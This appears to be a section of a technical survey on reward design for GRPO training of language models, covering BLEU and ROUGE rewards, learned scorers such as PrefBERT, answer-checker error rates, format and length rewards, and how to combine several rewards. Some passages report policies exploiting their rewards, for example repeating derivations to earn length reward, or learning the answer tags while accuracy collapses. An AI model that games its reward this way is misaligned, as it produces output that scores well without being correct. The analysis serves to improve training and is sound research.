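A coarser method embeds each text as a single vector. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) does this, gives no reward for similarities up to a threshold $\tau$, and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1. If this were the only reward under GRPO, the stretching would have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The threshold would still matter, because all answers below it get zero reward.

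### A false sentence that outscores a true one

Suppose the reference is "the clinic closed on Monday because of flooding" and the policy writes two answers, a false one, "the clinic closed on Monday because of fire", and a true one, "flooding shut the clinic on Monday".

The false answer has eight words, like the reference, and shares seven of them in order. Its precision and recall are both 7/8, so its ROUGE-L $F_1$ is 0.875. The true answer has six words, and its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the clinic on Monday". "Flooding" doesn't count because it comes at the start of one text and the end of the other. Its recall is 4/8, its precision is 4/6, and its $F_1$ is 0.57.

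| Metric | "… because of fire" (false) | "flooding shut the clinic …" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 $F_1$ | 0.875 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-2 $F_1$ | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L $F_1$ | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0 |
| BLEU, add-one smoothing | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Every metric in the table scores the false answer higher. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large or small the difference in score, so training makes the false answer more probable and the true one less probable. BERTScore would probably not reverse the ranking. It would rate "shut" as similar to "closed", but it would also rate "fire" as similar to "flooding", since both are disasters that close buildings.

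*RVLF* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on translating sign language into written Chinese, gives an example from an earlier system. For a sentence meaning "There is no medicine for regret in the world", that system produced a sentence about cheating without regret, which still scored 40 out of 100 on BLEU and 70 on ROUGE-L.

An overlap reward does score correct answers above incorrect ones when their phrasing is the same. If the policy had also written the reference sentence word for word, that answer would have scored 1 and beaten the one about a fire. The reward therefore reflects both style and content, and its usefulness in training depends on which of the two varies more across the policy's rollouts.

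### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the best case for overlap rewards. They first tested how often the response with the higher BLEU score is the one people prefer, which random guessing would get right half the time. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and excluded ties. For each prompt, they collected references from several language models, scored both answers against them with BLEU, and checked whether the user had preferred the higher-scoring one.

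| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, which has 27 billion parameters: 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results. BLEU is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it. The higher figure seems more likely, because the lower one would put the larger model behind the smaller one, which ranks below it on a standard benchmark. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close to the reward models in either case.

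Chang and colleagues conclude that agreement rises with the number of references, but their design can't quite establish this because the larger sets also included a better source. They started the multi-reference sets with Gemini and DeepSeek and added Claude only as the fourth. A single Claude reference scores nearly as high as five references. Gemini's answers did badly as references despite the model's strength, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, the larger the difference in length, the lower the agreement (a correlation of −0.78).

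BLEU's agreement with human preferences on Chatbot Arena also overstates how useful it will be in training. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from two different models, which may differ a lot in quality, whereas GRPO compares answers from the same policy. BLEU may rank these less reliably, since ROUGE's agreement with labellers was near chance in OpenAI's summarisation study.

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the training data of Tulu 3. Each prompt came with one reference answer. People had written about 45% of the references, and language models had written the rest. They had the starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts on which it got the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO for one pass over those prompts, with groups of eight answers of up to 512 tokens each.

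Choosing hard prompts made a large difference. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the untrained model averaged 34.3 over four instruction-following benchmarks. Training on the hardest prompts raised the average to 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 38.8 for medium ones. Training on the easiest prompts lowered it to 33.4, although the paper says that training helped in every case. Hard prompts may work better because a very low BLEU score often means that the model ignored the instruction, which is worth correcting. When the score is already high, there may be little left to learn except the reference's choice of words.

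The main experiment compared using BLEU as the reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same references, GRPO with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and GRPO with random rewards. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
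| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The Llama model was first trained on all 50,000 references because it could hardly follow prompts otherwise. Random rewards barely helped one Qwen model and hurt the other, so the gains from BLEU come from the score itself. BLEU is competitive with the reward model and up to 48 times as fast to compute.

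BLEU compares less well with supervised training. After one pass over the data, supervised training does worse than BLEU on both Qwen models. But when Chang and colleagues gave it the same 1,250 updates that GRPO makes in one pass, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller, and tied with it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, anyone who has the references could train the model to imitate them, and on these benchmarks BLEU has no clear advantage over doing so.

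Training on BLEU may improve factual accuracy. VeriScore automatically splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The BLEU-trained model scored highest on two sets of long-answer questions. On LongFact it scored 89.0, against 87.0 for the reward model's policy and 81.6 for the supervised model, and on AskHistorians it scored 54.2, against 50.5 and 51.4. On FreshQA it tied with the reward model's policy at about 60. On all three sets, a larger share of its claims also had support. This fits the clinic example, because once the policy phrases its answers like the references, the remaining differences between rollouts are more often in content.

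VeriScore, however, measures whether claims are supported, not whether the answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023, although she had died in 2022. VeriScore rejected only 3 of the answer's 19 claims, because most of the 19 were background, such as the claim that she had lived through both world wars.

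Chang and colleagues also ran a small human evaluation to check whether the BLEU-trained policy had only learned to match n-grams. Two co-authors who had not helped to set up the task compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained policies, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties. The second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained policy's answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, and may have preferred the BLEU-trained policy's answer less often than that. Among the 63 pairs where both annotators had a preference, their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evaluation makes it unlikely that the policy was grossly gaming BLEU, but it is too small to show that the two policies are equally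 good.

The annotators also never saw that the BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% to 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", because the researchers removed such openers before the comparison. The word appears in under 1% of the references, so BLEU hardly rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a latent tendency of the Qwen models.

### PrefBERT and the case against overlap

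Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), from the same university, argue against overlap rewards for long answers in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained Qwen models with GRPO to compare four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and their own scorer, PrefBERT. PrefBERT is a small network of 150 million parameters that takes the reference and the answer as input and predicts the rating, from 1 to 5, that a rater would give the answer. About 19,000 rated answers were enough to train it. PrefBERT still depends on a reference, so the experiment compares a learned way of using the reference with two fixed ones, ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

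The prompts came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, from Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model) and from LongForm, whose answers are passages from web documents. Both GPT-4 and people rated the trained models from 1 to 5. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy:

| Training | GPT-4 | People, reported overall | People, mean of the three prompt sets |
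|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| Supervised | 2.59 | 1.93 | 2.07 |

GPT-4 rated the policy lower after training with either overlap reward than before. The drop was larger for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, whose rating fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. Training with PrefBERT raised its rating from 3.21 to 3.74.

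The human ratings need careful interpretation. Four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts, 50 from each set. The paper reports an overall mean of 3.36 for PrefBERT, which can't be the average of its means on the three sets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5) because it is lower than all of them. The last column weights the sets equally. PrefBERT leads ROUGE-L by 0.05 in one column and by 0.35 in the other, and the overlap rewards score slightly above the untrained model in one and slightly below it in the other. In both columns, PrefBERT did best among the trained policies and training on overlap rewards made little difference.

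A learned scorer does not guarantee answers that people prefer. The policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which is larger than PrefBERT, wrote 710 words per answer on average, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT. GPT-4 ranked the wordier policy first, but people ranked it near the bottom. The BLEU study also used a language model as judge, though its wordiest policy, the supervised one, did not rank first.

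Li and colleagues noticed that the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training and suggested that its signal was too weak. This can't be quite right with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation turns small reward differences into full-strength updates. More likely, the small differences between rollouts had little to do with quality, so the updates were strong but didn't reliably improve it.

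### Radiology reports as sets of sentences

Exact word order is the wrong thing to reward when a text is really a list. In a chest X-ray report, the findings can come in any order. If the reference is "lungs are clear, heart is enlarged" and the policy puts the heart first, plain ROUGE-L drops to 0.5, although nothing has changed medically. (The version of ROUGE-L for whole summaries takes each reference sentence in turn and avoids this.)

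Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, therefore treat a report as a set of sentences. They embed each sentence as a vector and define the distance $d$ between two sentences as half of one minus their cosine similarity. Their Chamfer distance between the generated set $A$ and the reference set $B$ averages over nearest neighbours in both directions:

$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}d(a,b)+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}d(a,b)\right)$$

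An invented finding raises the left-hand sum, and an omitted one raises the right-hand sum. The reward is $1-D$. The Hausdorff distance is a stricter alternative that replaces the averages with maxima, so a single unmatched sentence determines the score.

Gulluk and colleagues trained three small vision-language models on real reports and then applied GRPO. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the Hausdorff reward raised RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings in two reports, from 0.202 to 0.219 on average. A reward for exact matches lowered it to 0.172. On the ReXGradient dataset, the Chamfer reward raised RadGraph F1 from 0.234 to 0.254.

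The average hides one worrying result for training on embeddings. With the Chamfer reward, the smallest model's BERTScore on ReXGradient rose from 0.339 to 0.367 while its RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224. Its reports became more similar to the references overall, but their clinical content matched less closely. This could happen because sentence embeddings can place "there is an effusion" near "there is no effusion". The main results consist entirely of automatic metrics, so they don't show whether a radiologist would prefer the new reports.

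### Why the results differ

The choice of metric doesn't explain the conflict between the two 2025 studies. BERTScore did not work as a reward for Li and colleagues, but Chang and colleagues used it with five references per prompt and scored 44.2 on their benchmarks, the same as with BLEU and five references.

The starting models differ more. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no training in following instructions, so any decent reference was better than what the models would write themselves. Li and colleagues began with Qwen models that the developers had already tuned. Even in Chang and colleagues' successful study, the BLEU-trained models scored below the developers' tuned versions. For the larger Qwen, the scores were 44.6 and 51.2 respectively.

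The references also differ in quality, and supervised training gives a rough measure of this. Training on the Tulu 3 references improved every model on average, but training on the references from Reddit, Alpaca and LongForm cut the tuned 3-billion-parameter model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59. Those references were worse than what the model could already write, so rewarding overlap with them made its writing worse, though GRPO on ROUGE-L lowered the rating by only 0.22. The radiology result fits this explanation, since a small model has much to learn from radiologists' reports.

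This explanation is plausible but untested. The studies also differ in group size (eight versus four), judges, and the use of hard prompts. Training an untuned and a tuned model on the same references, with everything else held fixed, would test the explanation directly.

### Choosing the references, the metric and the task

The choice of references deserves the most attention. Using 1,000 hard prompts with one reference each, Chang and colleagues trained models that scored 45.3 with the Tulu 3 references, 42.4 with Claude's, 41.9 with a small Llama model's, and only 34.6 with Gemini's, about the same as with no training. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut the policy's outputs off at 512, so many could not have matched their references in length. Agreement with human preferences was a poor guide to choosing references. Its correlation with the training result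 was 0.34 across five reference models, too few to distinguish it from zero. A short supervised run on the candidate references seems a more useful test, since it shows whether they make the model better or worse.

A trainer with no references can use the policy's own answers instead. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a policy towards the answers its samples agree on. This raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L on news summaries from 0.361 to 0.419, but a Mistral model's only from 0.230 to 0.243. The method can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

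Extra references are of limited help. In the same 1,000-prompt test, five references per prompt gave 44.2, less than the single Tulu 3 reference. ROUGE scores an answer against each reference and keeps the best result, so adding references can raise the score of a good paraphrase but can never lower the score of a false statement. In the clinic example, adding the reference "flooding forced the clinic to close on Monday" lifts the true answer from 0.57 to 0.71, while the false one stays at 0.875.

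When the references are good, the choice of metric makes only a modest difference. Rao and colleagues started from a supervised model with a BLEU score of 24.3 and reached 26.2 by training on BLEU, 25.7 on ROUGE-L, and 26.7 on an equal mix. All these gains were measured with metrics that were also used as rewards or are closely related to them. If ratings of similar answers exist, the PrefBERT result supports training a small scorer on them. Such a scorer can be very good at one narrow task and poor at a closely related one. Gehrmann found that CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two translations into Chinese 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, it picked the better one 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o.

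BLEU also requires a decision about smoothing. Without it, every answer that lacks a matching four-word run scores zero, and a group of such answers gives GRPO no training signal. Chang and colleagues used smoothing for this reason. A common form adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams, which raises the true clinic sentence's score from 0 to 0.27. But an answer with no matching four-word run then gets $p_4=1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of four-word runs in the answer, and this is larger for shorter answers. Smoothing can therefore give shorter answers a higher score where all would have tied at zero, and GRPO reinforces that difference at full strength even if it is small. For short texts, ROUGE-L or chrF avoids the problem.

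Overlap is a suitable reward when good answers are worded alike or the policy has little freedom to invent text. In *LexLattice* (2026), the policy summarises a document by picking whole paragraphs from it up to a word limit, and its reward is the average of three ROUGE scores. It can pick the wrong paragraphs, but it can't change "flooding" to "fire" or pad its answer. Overlap is less suitable for mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different and BLEU agreed poorly with human preferences. It is also a poor reward when a single word, such as a dose, a date or "not", determines whether the answer is right. If a policy already writes better than its references, rewarding it for resembling them won't help.

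## Rewarding format, constraints and matching answers

Some rewards check only one part of a text, such as a closing tag or the number at the end. They suit prompts where one word or number decides whether an answer is right, which overlap metrics handle badly. But small mistakes in the rule that finds the number and compares it with the answer key produce wrong rewards. Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while format and constraint checks mostly err by accepting bad ones.

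### Writing the checks

Suppose a prompt says that the Mill Road bridge is closed from the start of March to the end of June, and asks what fraction of the closure has passed by the end of April. The reference answer is 1/2, since 61 of the 122 days have passed. The prompt also tells the policy to reason first and then put its final answer between two tags.

A format check can use a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings:

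```
<answer>(.+?)</answer>
```

The pattern matches an opening tag, at least one character and the next closing tag, and the round brackets capture the text between the tags. Any content passes, including "banana" or a single space. In most programming languages the dot does not match a line break by default, so a correct answer spread over two lines fails unless the programmer changes that setting. If the prompt demonstrates the tags and the code searches it along with the rollout, every rollout passes, because the prompt already matches the pattern.

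For structured output, a JSON schema does a similar job. JSON is a text format made of named fields, and the schema lists the fields and what each may contain:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "required": ["road", "end_month"],
  "properties": {
    "road":      {"type": "string"},
    "end_month": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12} } }
```

An output with "Mill Road" and the number 7 passes, although the closure ends in June, month 6. An output with "Mill Road" and "6" in quotation marks fails, because the schema requires a number and the quotation marks make it a string.

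A length and keyword rule takes two lines:

```
words = split text at spaces
pass  = (number of words <= 20) and ("june" occurs in lowercase text)
```

This check accepts "The bridge will not reopen in June", and it would find "june" in "Juneau". Splitting at spaces also fails for Chinese, where a whole sentence would count as one word.

Checking an answer takes two steps, extraction and a test of equivalence:

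```
function answer_reward(text, key):
    found = all matches of <answer>(.+?)</answer> in text
    if found is empty: return 0
    a   = clean(last item in found)   # trim spaces, line breaks, final full stop
    key = clean(key)
    if a == key: return 1
    if a and key both parse as numbers:
        return 1 if they are exactly equal, else 0
    return 1 if symbolic algebra reduces a - key to 0, else 0
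```

Simpler versions misjudge some quite ordinary inputs:

| Key | Policy's answer | Rule | Verdict | Should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | `0.5` | Compare the strings | Reject | Accept |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | Parse without trimming | Reject | Accept |
| `10000` | `10001` | Allow a relative error of 0.01% | Accept | Reject |

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited the working software from which the second and third rows come. The tolerance in the third row lets 0.33333 count as 1/3, but the permitted error grows with the key. It is 0.9999 for a key of 9,999 and exactly 1 for a key of 10,000, so the audited checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. Requiring exact equality whenever the key is a whole number prevents these false acceptances.

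### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Tulu 3 rewarded

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek's prompt, which instructs the policy to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. R1-Zero received a format reward for following this template and an accuracy reward based on comparing its final answer with the key in mathematics and running test cases for code. The two rewards counted equally, so a wrong answer in the right tags earned as much as a correct answer outside them that the checker could still find.

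Tulu 3's reward had no separate format term. For school mathematics, its verification function compared the last number in the response with the answer key. For instructions with constraints, which made up about half the prompts, each type of constraint had its own function, such as one that counts words. Format therefore affected the reward only through answer extraction, but Gupta and Joshi cite the Tulu 3 paper for the finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

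### All or nothing, or partial credit

Both recipes were all-or-nothing on correctness. This is a natural choice for a competition answer, but it wastes information when a rollout can come close. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly 20 words and four rollouts have 18, 19, 23 and 40. An all-or-nothing rule gives each of them 0, so under GRPO the group has no reward signal. A partial-credit rule might use

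$$r=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|L-L^*|}{L^*}\right)$$

where $L$ is the rollout's length and $L^*$ the target. The rewards become 0.90, 0.95, 0.85 and 0, and the advantages +0.57, +0.70, +0.45 and −1.72. All the near misses become more likely, and the 40-word answer less so.

The formula comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, a benchmark of ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean that most people find easy, such as counting letters or writing a sentence of a set length. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic examples of the tasks with GRPO, once with all-or-nothing rewards and once with partial credit. For counting, the partial reward was $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the size of the error, so a count off by one earned 0.5 and a count off by two earned 0.2. The table gives scores in percent. "Words" covers the five tasks about whole words and sentences, and "parts"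 covers the five about letters and other components of words.

| Training | Words | Parts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.65 | 9.79 | 11.72 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 17.40 | 14.77 | 16.08 |
| GRPO, partial credit | 25.11 | 15.68 | 20.40 |

The test counts a sentence as correct only if its length is exactly right, so lenient marking doesn't explain the improvement. Almost all of the advantage of partial credit is in the first column. The reward code suggests this is because three of the five "parts" tasks (riddles, disguised words and characters drawn as dots) used an all-or-nothing reward in both runs.

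Partial credit did not help on every task where it applied. One task asks the policy to shuffle a list of words so that no two neighbouring words stay next to each other. The untrained model and the model trained with partial credit both succeeded 0.17% of the time. The partial-credit reward was still zero unless the rollout contained exactly the same words as the list, which could be up to 254 words long, so most rollouts probably received no partial credit.

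Partial credit also moves the reward away from the goal. If the target is 20 words, a policy that always writes 19 averages 0.95 but is never right, while one that writes 20 half the time and 10 otherwise averages 0.75 and is right half the time. Training on this formula therefore favours the policy that is never right. TASE shows that this need not happen in practice, though each score comes from one trained model. A trainer can guard against the problem by adding a bonus for hitting the target exactly.

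Lenient matching is riskier than partial credit. To mark a task that asks for three labelled sentences in order of length, Zhao and colleagues accept any answer that contains the right string of letters, so an answer listing all six possible orders would pass.

### How often answer checkers err, and in which direction

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey collects error rates for answer checkers, but the figures mean different things in the papers they come from.

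The survey reports that rule-based checkers have a precision of 0.99 or more and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics, citing *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, shown in the table, is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answer questions from four mathematics datasets and one general science dataset, and GPT-4o judged which answers were right. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

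| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The 86% of correct answers that Huang and colleagues say rule-based checkers accept on average is the figure for VERL's checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse mathematical notation and average 92% and 93%. The share of correct answers accepted was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to hard questions that only those models can solve and whose answers are difficult to compare. One rejected answer was $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, where the key had the symbol for choosing 4 items from $n$. Another was 45°, where the key had $\pi/4$. No general rule can settle the second case, because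 whether the two are equivalent depends on the question.

The survey also reports that 38.5% of rejected responses were correct, a figure from *TinyV* by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025). They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that contained a boxed answer but had been rejected by a common checker. Two language models independently judged 87,000 of these correct, and a manual review of 200 found one mistake. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 38% of all responses, but 87,000 out of roughly a million is under 9%. If the checker accepted most of the others, it rejected about one correct response in ten, in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer or the key, then formatting, then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the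 other.

The widest range in the survey, 53.8% to 95.2%, measures something else again. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for instance by adding a space or replacing a fraction with a decimal. Every rejection of such a rewrite is an error by construction, so nobody has to judge it. The audit covered four configurations of common checkers:

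| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath's string normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra tests | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The paper scores each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that checker is supposed to handle, so the inputs differ between checkers, although the paper describes them as identical. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range of scores narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

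Spaces, line breaks and full stops cause 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration, so trimming them with one line of code could raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it could parse. It failed only by crashing or otherwise returning no verdict, and training code that gives a crash a reward of 0 would make it look like a rejection.

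The audit is useful mainly as a list of things to fix. Its percentages do not predict how often a checker errs in training, because real answers end in a stray full stop less often than the rewrites do. Math-Verify's recall averages 93% on real answers, against 79.9% on the rewrites, which suggests how large the difference can be.

Extraction adds errors of its own, and these can go in either direction. One small testbed had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer GSM8K problems and compared three rules on 500 of its answers, with a language model judging which were right:

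| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The correct number occurs anywhere in the text | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| The last number is correct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The number between the tags is correct | 0.96 | 0.31 |

The first rule accepts a wrong answer if the right number appears in the working. The second fails on a closing sentence such as "Mike pays $3 every 7 days", because it takes the 7 as the answer. The third rejected 96 of 140 correct answers, mostly because the untrained model often left out the tags.

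A rule that checks equivalence accepts only the forms its programmer foresaw, so it rejects correct answers written in other forms. Format, length and keyword rules can accept bad answers, because they test conditions that are necessary for a good answer but not sufficient. False rejections are usually less dangerous in training, since a policy can't earn reward from them, but they do penalise correct answers and slow learning.

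### What a format reward teaches by itself

Two experiments removed the correct answer from the reward, with opposite results. The first used the same small testbed, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarding it only for putting an answer in tags. The share of rollouts with the right format rose from 0.438 to 0.967 within 20 steps and reached 1.000 after 100. Accuracy, measured on the last number in the text, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20 and to 0.025 by step 100. When the reward was instead given for having the correct number anywhere in the text, accuracy rose slightly and the share of rollouts with the right format fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Each result comes from a single random seed, but noise in the test is unlikely to explain a 20-point fall that persists at every later measurement.

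Xin and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and did much better without answers. Their format check required a boxed answer whose content parses as mathematics, so `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` passes and `\boxed{x +* 2}` does not. In some runs they added a reward for length. With $x$ as the rollout's length divided by the maximum, it is

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2 & \text{if } x\le 0.5\\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & \text{if } x>0.5\end{cases}$$

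A well-formed rollout received a reward of 1 plus this amount, and a malformed one received at most 0. A well-formed answer of half the maximum length therefore got 2, a one-line answer got slightly more than 1, and an answer that reached the maximum length got 0. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks for two sets of training problems.

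| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Correct answer | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| Format only | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| Format and length | 56.8 | 55.7 |

Rewarding format alone produced over 90% of the improvement that came from rewarding true answers. The paper also reports that rewarding format and length together beat rewarding true answers, but the evidence for that lead is weak. One of the three benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, and the lead there is two problems in one column and four in the other. The MATH-trained policies tied on a second benchmark, and the policy trained on true answers was ahead on the third. The safer conclusion is that the two rewards did about equally well. The model that Liu and colleagues had trained with Dr. GRPO did better than the run on true answers, scoring 60.0 on the same tests.

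The 7-billion-parameter model could already solve most of these problems. Given 64 attempts at each problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500, the untrained model found a correct answer to 94.0% of them, and no kind of training raised this above 94.4%. But it did not present its answers reliably. For example, it sometimes wrote one box after another, which the first 15 steps of training stopped. In a test with sampled answers, format-only training raised the share of well-formed answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the newly well-formed answers were correct as often as the others, they would account for about 6 of the 8.4 points gained in accuracy.

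Tidier formatting could not raise measured accuracy in the small testbed, because the accuracy measure took the last number whether or not there were tags. Training could only leave the reasoning unchanged or damage it. The damage likely occurred because the policy learned to write a tagged answer immediately and skip the working, which a small model needs to get the sum right. The 512-token limit would have favoured this behaviour, because a short answer always reaches its closing tag. Xin and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens and used thousands of problems. Their length reward can't explain why the larger model did not collapse, since the format-only run had no length reward and did not collapse either.

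Some rollouts earned length reward by repeating the same derivation several times, though repetition did not grow on average. The shape of the reward also mattered. Xin and colleagues had tried an earlier design that combined correctness with a reward rising in proportion to length. By step 54, 52.9% of rollouts were hitting the length limit, and accuracy fell.

Another reason not to generalise from the larger model is that it seems to improve under almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the same model's MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on true answers, while models from two other families gained little or got worse. Some of what looks like learning from format may therefore be peculiar to this model. Xin and colleagues expect only limited gains where the base model is weak. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did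 worse than that, learning the format perfectly but losing nearly all its accuracy, though this result needs to be checked with more seeds.

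## Combining several rewards into one

Trainers often want an answer to meet several criteria. For example, a summary should be enclosed in the right tags and resemble the reference, and a solution should be correct and not too long. GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, so the trainer has to combine the scores, and different ways of combining them can reinforce different answers.

### One group under six rules

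Suppose a prompt asks for a summary between two tags, and the policy writes four summaries. Each gets a format score $f$ of 1 or 0 and a ROUGE score $q$. The pairs $(f, q)$ are (1, 0.20), (1, 0.40), (0, 0.45) and (0, 0.35). The second summary has both tags and a ROUGE score close to the best, so it is the one to reinforce. The table gives each summary's advantage under six rules.

| Rule | Reward | (1, 0.20) | (1, 0.40) | (0, 0.45) | (0, 0.35) |
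|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $f+q$ | +0.77 | +1.20 | −0.88 | −1.09 |
| Weighted sum | $0.1f+q$ | −1.26 | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| Product | $f\times q$ | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Gate with a penalty | $1+q$ if $f=1$, otherwise −3 | +0.95 | +1.05 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Threshold | $q+f$ if $q\ge 0.3$, otherwise $q$ | −0.85 | +1.70 | −0.32 | −0.53 |
| Separate normalisation | Advantages for $f$ and for $q$, added | −0.60 | +1.53 | +0.07 | −1.00 |

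Adding the format and ROUGE rewards without weights reinforces the worst summary, because having the tags is worth a full point while the best and worst ROUGE scores differ by only 0.25. Weighting format at 0.1 overcorrects, and training then reinforces a summary without tags.

A format weight $w$ between 0.2 and 0.3 works for this group. The first summary's reward differs from the group mean by $0.5w-0.15$ and the third's by $0.10-0.5w$, so in that range both are below the mean and only the second summary gains. But if the ROUGE scores were twice as far apart, $w$ would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. No fixed weight would suit both groups, and the spread of scores varies between prompts and during training.

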